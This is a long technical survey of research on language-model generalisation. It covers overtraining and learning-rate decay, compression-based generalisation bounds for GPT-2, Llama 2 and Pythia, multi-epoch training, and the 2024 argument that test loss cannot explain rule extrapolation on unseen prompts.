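Later work has supported the effect but questioned whether the amount of text causes it. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, attribute the effect largely to the common practice of lowering the learning rate during pre-training. In one 3-billion-parameter model, the rate stayed constant for most of the run. Sharpness, the opposite of flatness, stayed level until the rate fell, then rose along with the amount the model forgot during fine-tuning. Sharpness could matter because, as in the two-parameter model, a step of the same size moves the sharper setting much further.

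Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. Springer and colleagues had lowered the learning rate to zero by the end of training in all their small models, so its final value cannot explain why the longer-trained ones were more fragile. But a longer run with this schedule also spends more steps at low rates, so the effects of training length and low learning rates remain hard to separate.

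Experiments that changed the learning rate support Rofin and colleagues' account. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) kept the rate constant to the end of pre-training. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way had a loss 0.127 higher than one trained with the best of six schedules that lowered the rate, but it scored 1.1 points higher after fine-tuning. With 1 billion parameters, the loss was 0.071 higher and the score after fine-tuning only 0.3 points higher.

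The damage from long pre-training depends partly on the method of fine-tuning, as well as on the pre-trained model. Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*, fine-tuned OLMo-1B again and found less damage when they changed the task gradually or kept mixing in pre-training text.

### How much the loss leaves open

The loss is still informative. Liu and colleagues held it almost constant, so their results cannot show how much it matters when it varies. They say that it generally tracks later performance, which is why developers use it to compare models. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) varied weight decay, a setting that shrinks the parameters slightly at each training step. Models with a lower loss tended to do better after fine-tuning, but a billion-parameter model with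 a loss of 2.609 did noticeably worse on reasoning tasks than versions with losses of 2.621 and 2.706.

Tay and colleagues' figures support the obvious objection that such differences are small compared with those produced by scale. From their standard Small model to their XXL model, which is about 185 times larger, the loss falls from 2.021 to 1.430 and the average score rises by 11.6 points. Across the 14 models for which they list both numbers, the correlation between loss and average score is −0.96. However, they selected most of these models for efficiency. Among models whose depth they varied more freely, size still predicted the loss but barely predicted the SuperGLUE score.

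Tay and colleagues accept that a tiny model will not beat a huge one, whatever its shape. They reply that developers usually choose between models of similar size, where the one with the lower loss can be the worse choice. Further gains from scale also require many more parameters. Going from XL to XXL takes nearly four times as many and adds 0.8 points, while making XL deeper takes 1.3 times as many and adds 1.0.

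Larger models may be less affected. Springer and colleagues saw no overtraining in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model at up to 3 trillion tokens. But that is only about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with 3,000 for OLMo-1B, so this is not evidence that size removes the problem. Han and colleagues, whose largest model had 4 billion parameters, suggest that for very large models a much lower loss may matter more than being easier to adapt.

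Liu and colleagues could generate as much new text as they needed, so overfitting was not an issue, and their models predicted new text from the same source almost perfectly. A generalisation bound on the pre-training loss cannot explain why a probe reaches 89.9% accuracy on one network's activations and 83.1% on another's. A bound on the probe would not explain it either, because it could show only that the probe's accuracy on new examples is close to its accuracy on the examples used to fit it. The difference comes from the activations that pre-training produced.

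However, the largest gaps required a deliberately sabotaged network or a hand-built lookup table, neither of which ordinary training produced. Loss may therefore be a much better guide to the abilities of normally trained models than these extreme cases suggest, but then the training method is part of the explanation.

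## 2023 to 2026: generalisation bounds for language models

A bound on the pre-training loss might explain why a language model predicts new text about as well as its training text, though it cannot distinguish between two models with the same loss. By 2022, compression bounds had loosely explained the equivalent result for image classifiers. This is harder for language models because the loss has no upper limit, the tokens in a document are not independent examples, and the models have more parameters than there are documents in their training data.

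In December 2023, Lotfi and colleagues published the first informative bounds for language models. They used the smallest GPT-2 architecture, with 124 million parameters, and OpenWebText, a collection of web pages with about 9 billion tokens. They counted each document as one example. Scoring a sample of 10,000 documents instead of the whole collection made the calculation 900 times faster, which implies that the collection had about 9 million documents, or one for every 14 parameters.

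### Smoothing and extreme compression

Lotfi and colleagues capped the loss by mixing the model's predictions with blind guessing. For a vocabulary of V tokens and a small number α,

smoothed probability = (1 − α) × model's probability + α / V.

No token now gets a probability below α/V, so the loss cannot exceed log₂(V/α). With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and α = 0.1, the cap is 18.9 bits. The smoothing raises the loss by at most 0.15 bits per token, because the right token always keeps at least 90% of its probability. A smaller α would add less to the loss but raise the cap, which widens the margin. Lotfi and colleagues picked the value that gave the best bound.

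Lotfi and colleagues also needed a very small file. As in their work on CIFAR-10, they stored only the changes to a set of random starting weights. Storing the changes to a 768 × 768 weight matrix would normally take about 590,000 numbers. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a technique for fine-tuning with fewer trained parameters, represents the changes as the product of two thin matrices. If these are 768 × 4 and 4 × 768, they have 6,144 entries in total. Their method, SubLoRA, generates those entries from a still shorter list of rounded numbers.

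| Training method | Guaranteed loss (bits per token) | Loss on held-out text |
|---|---|---|
| SubLoRA | 12.12 | 10.53 |
| LoRA alone | 13.09 | 11.21 |
| Short list alone | 14.59 | 13.85 |
| Ordinary training | 70.76 | 4.35 |
| Random guessing | 15.62 | 15.62 |

The SubLoRA bound is only 1.6 bits above the model's loss on held-out text, but the model is poor. A model choosing evenly among about 1,500 tokens would have a loss of 10.53 bits. The equivalent number for the ordinary model is 20 tokens. The SubLoRA model often produced ungrammatical text, and the bound for the model that wrote reasonable sentences was vacuous.

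The bounds depend on structure in the data, as the CIFAR-10 bounds did. When Lotfi and colleagues shuffled the tokens within each training sequence, the bounds got worse, and the bound on the share of next tokens predicted wrongly became vacuous.

Lotfi and colleagues also report that larger models get better bounds, which would fit with practice, but the evidence is thin. Four larger models, with 354 to 849 million parameters, had bounds between 11.95 and 12.10 bits, at most 0.17 bits better than the smallest model's, and the bounds did not improve steadily with size. However, the researchers had tuned their settings thoroughly only for the smallest model, so the larger ones may be capable of better bounds.

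### Counting tokens instead of documents

Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, found a way to count every token as an example. For a model fixed in advance, they compare its loss on each token of the training text with its expected loss if the source drew that token again after the same preceding text. The difference has an expected value of zero whatever came before, so the differences form what is called a martingale difference sequence. Azuma's inequality shows that their average stays close to zero, much as it would if the differences were independent.

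The rest of the argument is the one for countable-hypothesis bounds. With m tokens and a loss that varies over a range of Δ bits, every model h satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

expected loss on redrawn tokens ≤ training loss + Δ √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2m ).

Because m is now the number of tokens, the model's file can be far larger. Lotfi and colleagues no longer had to change how the model was trained and could instead round the parameters of a finished model.

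Lotfi and colleagues also computed bounds for Meta's Llama 2 models, rounded to 2 bits per parameter, using Amber, a dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens. The 7-billion-parameter model takes up about 14 billion bits. With α = 0.1, Δ is 18.1 bits, and the formula gives a margin of about 1.2 bits. They report a bound of 4.28 bits for this model, compared with 14.97 for random guessing. They did not know what text Meta had trained it on, but the bound is valid whatever that text was.

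These were the first informative bounds for language models that people use in practice. The bounds are worse for larger models, at 4.51 bits for the 13-billion-parameter model and 6.39 bits for the 70-billion-parameter model. The largest model has a lower training loss than the smallest, but its file is ten times as large, which raises the margin in the example to 3.6 bits.

Lotfi and colleagues also checked whether such bounds cover only simple word statistics. They calculated the same kind of bound for Markov chains, which predict the next token from a table of how often each token followed the last few. The best Markov chain had a bound of 10.5 bits, and chains with longer contexts had worse bounds because their tables grew too large. GPT-2's bound was 7.6 bits, but a version that could see only the last four tokens had a bound of 7.9. Access to the earlier text, which carries most of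 the meaning, therefore improved the bound by only 0.3 bits.

### Which loss the bound limits

The token-level bound covers a narrower kind of new data than the document-level bound. Suppose the training text contains "The train to Leeds leaves at noon". The token-level bound covers the loss on a new continuation of "The train to Leeds leaves at" from the same source, such as "six". It covers continuations of "The ferry to Calais leaves at" only if that context also appears in the training text. The document-level bound covers both because it applies to whole new documents from the same source.

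A lookup table could therefore do perfectly on the loss that the token-level theorem bounds, the loss on redrawn tokens, by storing the right probabilities for every context in the training text. It would have no entry for any other context. The theorem would not give this table a good guarantee, because its file would be enormous. But a small loss on redrawn tokens does not by itself imply a small loss on new contexts.

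Lotfi and colleagues reply that the next token is often hard to predict, especially at the start of a sentence, so a model cannot do well on redrawn tokens just by repeating the ones it saw. They also estimated the loss on redrawn tokens for four sizes of GPT-2, using Llama 2 to supply the new tokens, and found a 97.9% correlation with accuracy on other language tasks. This is weak support because, with only four models, almost anything that improves with size would correlate strongly with accuracy. The correlation is also with the loss that the theorem limits, not with the bound itself. From the smallest GPT-2 to a version six times larger, the bound rose from 7.61 to 10.47 bits while accuracy improved.

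Fixed contexts suit some uses. Biologists who design antibodies, for example, often start from a known sequence and ask a model for changes to it. Lotfi and colleagues obtained a bound of 1.62 bits for a 94-million-parameter model of antibody sequences, compared with 4.86 bits for guessing.

### A bound for models that grow with their data

A bound that gets worse with size cannot explain why larger models do better. Finzi and colleagues pointed out that developers normally increase the training data when they enlarge a model. The Chinchilla scaling law, an empirical formula from 2022, predicts the loss from the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D. It implies that the best use of a given amount of computing power is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter, whatever the model's size.

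Finzi and colleagues measure complexity by the size of the model's file divided by the number of training tokens. In nats, the units that go with natural logarithms (1 nat is 1.44 bits), a model with b bits per parameter has a complexity of

C ≈ (N / D) × b × ln 2.

If a model ten times larger trains on ten times as much text, C stays the same. Their theorem then says that, with high probability,

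loss on redrawn tokens − training loss ≤ C ln V + Σ√C + √(2C) + quantisation gap.

The first term is the complexity, C, multiplied by the loss of random guessing. The 2024 bound has √(C/2) instead of C, which makes a large difference when C is small. For example, when C is 0.1, √(C/2) is 0.22. The improvement comes from an inequality that accounts for how much the loss varies from token to token. Averages converge faster when the individual values vary little, which is also why a model with no training errors has a tighter bound than one with some.

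That variation appears in the second term, where Σ reflects how much the loss on each token tends to differ from the loss expected under the model's own probabilities at that position. Σ cannot fall to zero because text is partly random.

The third term is the amount that smoothing adds to the bound. Finzi and colleagues worked out the best α in advance, roughly C/(1 + C), so no search is needed. The quantisation gap is how much the training loss rises when the parameters are rounded to b bits. Using fewer bits makes C smaller but this gap larger.

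The theorem compares the smoothed and rounded model's loss on redrawn tokens with the original model's training loss.

Finzi and colleagues work through a typical case with a vocabulary of 50,000, 3 bits per parameter and 20 tokens per parameter. C is then 3 × 0.693 / 20, or about 0.10, which they round up to 1/9.

| Term | Size in nats per token |
|---|---|
| C ln V | 1.22 |
| Σ√C | 0.03 |
| √(2C) | 0.47 |
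| Quantisation gap | 0.10 |
| Total | 1.82 |

Random guessing has a loss of about 11 nats, so the guaranteed loss of 3.8 is far from vacuous. The bound is still loose, because it allows a gap of 1.8 nats between the training loss of about 2 and the loss on new text, while developers observe a gap close to zero. A gap of 1.8 nats would mean that the model typically gave the right token one sixth as much probability on new text as on training text.

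### Results on Pythia

Finzi and colleagues tested their bound on Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Pythia's training data and many intermediate versions of the models are public, so they could use the version of each model that had been trained on 20 tokens per parameter. They rounded the parameters to 4 bits and left out the 12-billion-parameter model because it no longer worked after rounding.

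The guaranteed loss fell as the models grew, along with the training loss. Σ fell as well, in line with the formula 0.27 + 8337 × N^(−0.54), which gives 0.75 for 70 million parameters and 0.31 for 7 billion. The quantisation gap also shrank. (Σ is about 0.1 in the worked case. With a value of 0.3, the total there would rise by less than 0.1 nats.)

But the two largest terms did not shrink. At 4 bits and 20 tokens per parameter, C is 0.14 for a model of any size, so C ln V is about 1.5 nats and √(2C) is about 0.5. On this evidence, the guaranteed gap falls a little with scale and then levels off at around 2 nats. It would keep falling only if C fell, meaning that larger models contained less information per training token.

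### How much information training puts into a model

Finzi and colleagues argue that they do. Suppose a sender wants to transmit the training text to a receiver, and both have the same untrained model. The sender encodes the first stretch of text using the model's probabilities, which takes as many bits as the model's loss on it. Both then train their copies on that stretch in exactly the same way, so their models are still identical for the next one. By the end, the receiver has the whole text and the trained model, and the length of the message is the sum of the losses on each stretch.

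Encoding the same text with the finished model would have taken fewer bits. The difference is an estimate of how much information training put into the model. On a graph of the loss during training, it is the area between the curve and its final level.

Loss curves flatten, so later text adds less to this area than earlier text. Under the Chinchilla law, the part of the loss that more data can remove is proportional to D^(−0.37), so the area grows as D^0.63. Ten times as much text would give only 4.3 times as much information, and C would fall by more than half. In the Pythia models, the estimate grew roughly with the square root of model size. It was larger than the 4-bit file size for every model tested, so it gave worse bounds, but the trend suggests that it would fall below the file size at around 20 to 30 billion parameters.

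This is a good reason to expect the gap to shrink, but not a proof. If a better method could use the finished model to encode the text in fewer bits, the model would contain more information than the estimate suggests. The bound also shrinks slowly, because its smoothing term depends on the square root of C and so falls only as D^(−0.185). Halving that term takes about 40 times as much data. The removable part of the loss falls with an exponent twice as large. The bound therefore allows the gap to eventually dominate the test loss, which Finzi and colleagues wanted to rule out. They suspect that a better way of capping the loss would remove the slow term.

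Finzi and colleagues infer from the shape of the loss curve that a model contains little information for its size, but acknowledge that they have not explained why the curve has that shape. They argue separately that the parameters of larger models are easier to round, based on the curvature of the loss around their trained values, but they do not know what causes that curvature. They find it intuitive that success on redrawn tokens should carry over to whole new sequences, but say this needs more work. They add that it may matter more to limit the difference in quality between generated and natural text, since people use these models to write. Some later theory bounds the reward on a task instead of the loss.

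### Bounds from 2026

*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, 2026) measures a model's complexity by its internal activity instead of its parameters. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The complexity depends on how many of the dictionary's features the model uses. On sequences of 32 tokens, the bound for GPT-2 is 14.84 bits, compared with 15.62 for guessing, and the bound for Gemma-2B is 13.60 bits, compared with 17.97 for guessing.

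These bounds do not explain why pre-training generalises. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal treat the language model and the autoencoder as fixed and test them on 70,000 held-out sequences. A bound for a fixed model needs no complexity term, and they concede that applying Hoeffding's inequality directly would be tighter. For Gemma-2B, it would give a margin of about 0.09 bits, whereas their complexity term alone adds 6.5 bits. That term accounts for a search over sets of features that they introduced, which is unrelated to the search that training carried out. Gemma-2B also used 16,001 of the 16,384 features, so the sets were not very selective.

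Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, return to the idea of a surrogate. To bound a target model's error, they bound the error of a simpler model, measure on extra data how often the two models disagree, and add the two numbers. This works for any target model without changing it. Their GPT-2 result is for a version that classifies product reviews as positive or negative, so it doesn't guarantee anything about next-token prediction. The bound is 0.152 on a loss that cannot exceed 0.18, and the model's loss on test reviews is 0.010.

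Other theorists make assumptions about the text. *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Next-Token Prediction under Markovian Data* (2026) derives a bound for data in which each token depends only on a limited number of earlier tokens. This assumption is at best an approximation for natural language.

### Why one pass needs no theorem

*Why you don't overfit, and don't need Bayes* (Aitchison, 2024) gives a much simpler reason for a small generalisation gap in a language model that sees each piece of training text only once. When a new batch arrives, the model's parameters depend on earlier batches but not on this one, so its loss on the batch before training on it is an unbiased estimate of its loss on new text.

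When training data never repeat, each update points, on average, in the direction that lowers the test loss fastest. Training therefore lowers the test loss directly, and there is no separate training loss to overfit. *Practical recommendations for gradient-based training of deep architectures* (2012) made this observation about any learner trained this way, and *One Epoch Is All You Need* (2019) reported that language models did not overfit in a single epoch (one pass over the data).

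The argument accounts for the main observation, that the loss developers record during training closely matches the loss on new text, without referring to compression or the number of parameters. Finzi and colleagues' estimate of information also relies on the fact that those losses are measured on text the model has not yet been trained on. However, the argument does not limit the gap as the theorems define it, so a finished model may still predict text it was trained on a little better than new text. It also does not explain why the test loss falls as far as it does.

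A test on held-back text also gives a guarantee that is hard to improve on. With 10,000 held-out documents and α = 0.1, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of about 0.23 bits for a finished GPT-2 model at 95% confidence, and the margin would be no wider for a model a thousand times larger. The compression bounds are valuable only if they explain something that such a test cannot. They add a reason why a model succeeds on new data, which is that it has a short description, and this reason still applies after many passes over the training data.

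### What happens when the text repeats

Aitchison's argument fails on the second pass through the training data, because the parameters already depend on the text. The case of repeated data is becoming more important. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) predicts that developers will repeat data more often, since computing power is growing faster than the supply of natural text.

Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, trained language models repeatedly on fixed sets of 10 to 100 million tokens. The training loss kept falling, but the loss on new text reached its lowest point after about 9 to 14 epochs and then rose, widening the gap between the two. Larger models reached that point sooner. Averaging the outputs of several separately trained models reduced the rise, which suggests that much of it comes from errors peculiar to each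 model. In a simplified mathematical model that they could analyse exactly, only these individual errors kept growing, while the errors shared by all the models stayed limited.

Repeating training text a few times does little harm. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) compared repeated text with fresh text in models of 23 to 361 million parameters. A token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a fresh one. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half after four or five epochs when models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter in total, and after about ten epochs at 300 tokens per parameter.

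Chai and Xiong also measured how much higher the loss was than after the same amount of training on fresh text. It depended mainly on a single quantity,

z = (number of epochs − 1) × parameters / unique tokens,

and was about 0.02 × z^1.07 bits per byte of text. Ten epochs over 20 unique tokens per parameter would then cost less than 0.01 bits per byte, while ten epochs over one unique token per parameter would cost 0.21. This explains why larger models seem to overfit sooner. On the same fixed body of text, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. When the amount of unique text grew with the model, the best number hardly changed.

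The ratio of parameters to unique tokens also determines the complexity C in Finzi and colleagues' bound, so the same ratio makes overfitting possible in theory and in experiments. The number of epochs matters in the experiments but does not appear in the bound, whose two largest terms are the same after one pass as after fifty. Because the bound holds for every way of training, it does not determine when a particular run will begin to overfit. The order of the text matters too. Chai and Xiong found that going over one portion of the data several times before moving to the next raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte, with the same model size, text and number of repeats.

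Training settings also affect how much harm repeated text does. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of models on repeated text and found that each further pass did more damage than the one before. Raising weight decay to ten times its usual strength cut the damage by about 70%. There is little overfitting for such techniques to prevent when a model is trained in a single pass.

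In fine-tuning, repeating data can even help. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on examples of long step-by-step reasoning did better after many passes over 200 examples than after one pass over a larger set with the same number of updates. With repetition, the model also lost less of its general knowledge. The researchers measured accuracy on mathematics and science questions, which need not fall when the loss on new text rises.

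## May 2024: the argument from prompts the training data never contains

In a position paper at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning, Reizinger and colleagues argued that even a perfect guarantee about the loss on new text would leave the most interesting abilities of language models unexplained. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Large language models predict new text from their training source about as well as their training text, and they predict both well.
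2. Models with the same loss on that source, or almost the same, can differ in how they respond to unfamiliar prompts, whether they learn from examples in a prompt and how easily they adapt to new tasks.
3. Something that two models share cannot explain why only one of them has an ability.
4. Therefore, a low loss on new text does not explain why trained models have these abilities. Whatever leads training to one low-loss model instead of another needs a theory of its own.

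The paper leaves the third step implicit. That step implies that a low loss is not enough for these abilities. Lowering the loss may still be necessary to acquire them, since an untrained network has none of them.

After the random-label experiment of 2016, theorists had to ask which of many perfect fits to the training data a network would reach. Reizinger and colleagues hold that language models are now in the saturation regime, so theorists must likewise ask which of the many models with the lowest possible test loss training will reach.

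"Understanding LLMs Requires More Than Statistical Generalization" calls a property non-identifiable if the data distribution does not settle whether a model has it, and distinguishes three cases. In functional non-identifiability, two models match the data distribution exactly but respond differently to prompts that never occur in it. In ε-non-identifiability, a term the paper introduced, a model comes within a tiny KL divergence ε of the data distribution but still lacks one of its properties, such as in-context learning. In parameter non-identifiability, two parameter settings compute the same function but respond differently to fine-tuning.

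### Two rules and a broken prompt

Reizinger and colleagues illustrate functional non-identifiability with a language whose sequences, such as "ab" and "aaabbb", follow two rules: the numbers of a's and b's are equal, and no a comes after a b. The prompt "abaa" breaks the second rule, so nothing added to it can produce a valid sequence. But adding "bb" gives "abaabb", which has three of each letter and satisfies the first rule. Reizinger and colleagues call it rule extrapolation when a model follows one rule after the prompt has broken the other.

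A model that had learned this language would almost never generate "abaa", because a valid sequence that starts with "ab" ends there. But a user can type it, and the network then calculates next-token probabilities as it would for any other prompt.

These probabilities have no effect on the loss. A language model's probability for a sequence is the product of its next-token probabilities, and taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The KL divergence between a source p and a model q therefore splits into one term for each possible beginning s of a sequence:

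KL(p‖q) = Σ p(s) · KL( p(next token | s) ‖ q(next token | s) ).

The weight p(s) is the probability that a sequence from the source begins with s. It is positive for "aa" and zero for "abaa". Suppose that, after "abaa", one model gives "b" a probability of 99% and another gives 99% to ending the sequence. Both predictions add exactly zero to the KL divergence, and so nothing to the loss.

If two models make the same predictions after every beginning that the source can produce, they have the same loss, however much they differ after other beginnings. This part of the argument applies to imperfect models too.

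A real network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training on valid sequences does change its response to "abaa". The formula implies only that the loss does not favour one response over another. The response is a side effect of how the network fits the valid sequences.

### What trained networks did

Reizinger and colleagues trained a small five-layer transformer on this language, with about 110,000 parameters judging by its published dimensions. The training data contained all 128 valid sequences of up to 256 letters, so a lookup table could have reached the lowest possible loss.

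The researchers then gave the network all 256 possible prompts of eight letters. Five of them, such as "aaaaaabb", can still become valid sequences. The other 251 cannot, and the researchers tested whether the network completed these with equal numbers of a's and b's.

They also trained two other versions on extra examples that began with an excluded prompt. The adversarial version's examples ended with one a or one b too many, and the oracle version's ended with equal numbers of each. The extra training applied only to the completions, so neither version learned to produce the prompts.

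| Training | Validation loss | Completions with equal numbers | Range across runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0215 | 43.7% | 33.9–62.9% |
| Adversarial | 0.0223 | 0% | 0% |
| Oracle | 0.0199 | 83% | 63.4–100% |

The figure for ordinary training is an average over 20 runs with different random starting points. Reizinger and colleagues concluded that the loss does not determine how a network completes the excluded prompts, since the three versions had similar losses and very different scores. They also concluded that something other than the loss must favour rule extrapolation, because ordinary training still produced a score well above chance.

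### How good is 43.7%?

The paper puts chance at zero, the score of an untrained network. This baseline is too low, because some very simple strategies do much better. In *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models*, a follow-up by five of the original six researchers, Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) calculated that choosing at random between "a", "b" and ending the sequence would score 15.4%.

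A model that always ends the sequence immediately does better still, scoring 27.5%, because 69 of the 251 excluded prompts already contain four of each letter. One architecture in the follow-up, a simple linear model, did this. It had learned so little that its loss was more than 100 times that of the others.

All 20 ordinary runs beat this score, so the networks had learned something more, but the average margin was only 16 percentage points. If a typical network got all 69 balanced prompts right, it corrected just over a fifth of the remaining 182.

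A third strategy is to add b's when there are too few but never to add a's. This would be a natural result of training on sequences in which no a ever follows a b. A network using this strategy would correctly complete the 69 balanced prompts and the 89 with too many a's, but fail on the 93 with too many b's. It would score 158 out of 251, or 62.9%, the same as the best ordinary run. The match could be a coincidence, and the published averages do not show which prompts each network completed correctly. However, the match suggests that a network could score well by counting how many b's are missing, without having learned a general rule that the numbers of a's and b's must be equal.

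Equal numbers of a's and b's may also not be the right response to an impossible prompt. In a pilot study, Mészáros and colleagues showed 14 people examples of valid sequences and asked them to complete prompts such as "baab" as they saw fit. Only 41.5% of the completions had equal numbers. Reizinger and colleagues' argument requires only a difference between models, not a correct answer. But calling rule extrapolation a desirable ability assumes that it is worth having, and Mészáros and colleagues acknowledge that they started without a principled reason for calling it rational.

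### How equal are the losses?

The three versions' losses are close but not equal. The oracle networks have the lowest loss and the highest score, and the adversarial networks have the reverse.

The differences look larger when measured from the lowest possible loss. If all 128 sequences are equally likely, the uncertainty about which one will occur is ln 128, or 4.85 nats. The reported losses are consistent with an average over 257 positions, the length of the longest sequence with its end marker, with shorter sequences padded to match. The lowest possible loss is then 4.85 / 257, or about 0.0189. The ordinary networks are 0.0026 above it, the adversarial ones 0.0034 and the oracle ones 0.0010. The adversarial networks are therefore more than three times as far from a perfect fit as the oracle networks, and none of the three versions has quite reached saturation.

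Chance may explain part of this, since the standard deviation between ordinary runs (0.0011) was larger than the gap between the ordinary and adversarial averages (0.0008). The oracle's advantage is harder to attribute to chance. Practice at balancing letters may have helped those networks count in valid sequences too, in which case the loss would be informative about rule extrapolation after all.

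The follow-up contains better evidence that a lower loss does not reliably go with a higher score. Mészáros and colleagues trained other kinds of network on the same language. An LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time, and Mamba, a newer alternative to the transformer, both reached a loss of 0.019, which equals the floor to three decimal places. The LSTM completed 37.6% of the excluded prompts with equal numbers, and Mamba completed 29.6%. The transformer had a higher loss, 0.022, but scored 65.7%. This comparison has its own weaknesses, because it rests on five runs of each network and uses the best score reached at any time during training. Still, the networks with the lower loss had the lower scores, which is the reverse of the result in the original experiment.

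It is easy to construct networks by hand that have exactly equal losses but behave differently. Any trained network can be modified to end the sequence whenever the prompt contains an a after a b. Its loss on valid sequences stays exactly the same, but its score on the excluded prompts becomes 27.5%. This proves the second step of the argument for this language, but ordinary training would not produce such a model. The experiments are needed to show that training can produce networks with similar losses and different behaviour.

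### From a small network to large ones

The mathematics applies to models of any size, but the measured differences might not hold for larger ones. A network with 110,000 parameters and 128 training sequences is a poor stand-in for a language model trained on trillions of tokens, and Mészáros and colleagues themselves call the original experiment limited.

Evidence from larger models is less direct. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OLMo2 and OPT models and tested them repeatedly on several datasets that differed from the fine-tuning data. They then removed the part of each result that performance on the original task could predict, and checked whether the remainders were correlated across datasets. The correlation was positive for some pairs of datasets and negative for others, and the pattern varied between models.

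This supports Reizinger and colleagues in one respect, since performance on familiar data did not fully explain performance on unfamiliar data. It also creates a difficulty for them, because if success on one unfamiliar dataset does not predict success on another, there may be no general ability to handle new kinds of input for a theory to explain. However, the study concerns fine-tuning, and its test sets contained unfamiliar text, not prompts that the source could never produce.

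One of the paper's authors later made a stronger claim. *Understanding LLMs Requires More Than Statistical Generalization [Paper Reflection]* (2025), a commentary on the blog of the software company Neptune, calls comparing models by their test loss "nearly meaningless". This goes well beyond the evidence. When models' losses clearly differ, loss is usually a good guide to later performance, as Tay and colleagues' figures illustrate. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) compared loss with effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions in which a network's weight matrices act, and found that loss on familiar data was the better indicator of behaviour on unfamiliar data. This is only modest support for using loss, because effective rank did not predict performance consistently across training set-ups. The 2024 argument concerns models whose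 losses are almost the same, so it gives no reason to ignore large differences.

### Is this only the problem of induction?

No finite set of observations determines what happens in cases nobody has observed. Philosophers have known this for centuries, and it applies to every theory of learning. An argument that relied only on this fact would not show a weakness specific to statistical theory.

Reizinger and colleagues present non-identifiability as a well-known result and claim only to draw out its practical consequences for language models. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022), an earlier machine-learning paper, had already made the more specific point that, without further assumptions, tests on familiar data are not a reliable way to choose a model for unfamiliar data. It describes a method for training several models that perform similarly on familiar data but differently elsewhere,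 a situation known as underspecification. It also warns that in an underspecified problem a model may do well on unfamiliar data by accident, which applies to the 43.7% too.

More data would not solve the problem of prompts that the source never produces. Mészáros and colleagues give a minimal example with a source that produces two binary digits, the first of which is always 1. One model predicts that a 0 in first place would always be followed by 0, and another predicts that it never would be. Even an infinite number of samples could not distinguish the two models. More data do help with ordinary new samples, and a generalisation bound quantifies how much. Bounds of this kind therefore cannot cover excluded prompts, though this limit was already known.

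### The prior in a modern bound

No published reply seems to dispute the paper by name, but Wilson's defence of older theory suggests an answer. The prior in a compression or PAC-Bayes bound is an inductive bias, so statistical theory already seems to contain what Reizinger and colleagues say it lacks. They come close to agreeing when they describe inductive biases as similar to a prior distribution over models.

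A preference can determine predictions where the data do not. Wilson's polynomial, for example, has a penalty on high powers of x. If it fitted a straight line to the data, it would continue that line far beyond the last data point, although countless other polynomials fit the data just as well and curve away there.

However, a bound covers only new samples from the same source. Suppose two networks respond identically to every valid beginning and differ only after "abaa". They have the same training loss and the same true loss. If the prior gives one of them more weight, that network gets a tighter bound, but the bound is still on the true loss, which does not depend on how the network responds to "abaa".

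Bayes' rule gives the same result. After observing some data, the odds between two models h₁ and h₂ are

P(h₁ | data) / P(h₂ | data) = P(h₁) / P(h₂) × P(data | h₁) / P(data | h₂).

The last ratio is always 1 for these two networks, because they give every valid sequence the same probability. More data therefore never change the odds, and the prior keeps its influence on excluded prompts. Mészáros and colleagues contrast this with Solomonoff induction, where enough data eventually outweigh the prior.

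A bound holds for any prior, but predicting how a network will respond to an excluded prompt such as "abaa" requires a prior that describes which solutions training actually tends to produce. If researchers could establish those tendencies, they could explain the response without the bound.

### What "inductive bias" leaves to explain

Reizinger and colleagues attribute rule extrapolation to inductive bias by elimination. They argue that since the loss does not determine the behaviour, something else about training must. But the term covers anything that makes training prefer one solution to another, and the Neptune commentary includes the architecture, the data and the optimisation method under it. A term this broad can guide the search for an explanation, but it does not predict how well a model will extrapolate, since a score of 5% or 95% would have been as consistent with it as 43.7%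 was.

The paper does list some more specific biases. For example, gradient descent on certain simple linear networks ends at a sparse solution, in which most weights are zero, although nothing in the loss rewards sparsity. Other studies found that networks learn simple functions first, starting with linear ones. Such findings are more useful than the general label because they could be shown to be false. In 2024 none of them predicted what a transformer would do with "abaa". The follow-up proposed that a preference for simpler rules predicts this, which later experiments could test.

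The paper's research programme, which is meant to fill this gap, has three parts. The first is to measure kinds of generalisation that the average loss does not capture. Compositional generalisation includes understanding "black cat" from "black" and "cat". Systematic generalisation means combining rules, for instance to work out that someone's granddaughter's sister is also a granddaughter. Symbolic generalisation includes applying a method learned with particular numbers to an equation with letters in their place. Reizinger and colleagues suggest adapting the tools of statistical theory to bound these quantities, or the accuracy of in-context learning, instead of the loss.

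The second part is to study what makes a model easy to adapt to new tasks. They recommend doing this with artificial languages, whose rules researchers can vary and combine, and with simplified accounts of what a transformer can compute. One such account is RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer. A task that a short RASP program can solve might be easy for a transformer to learn, even if it is hard by other standards.

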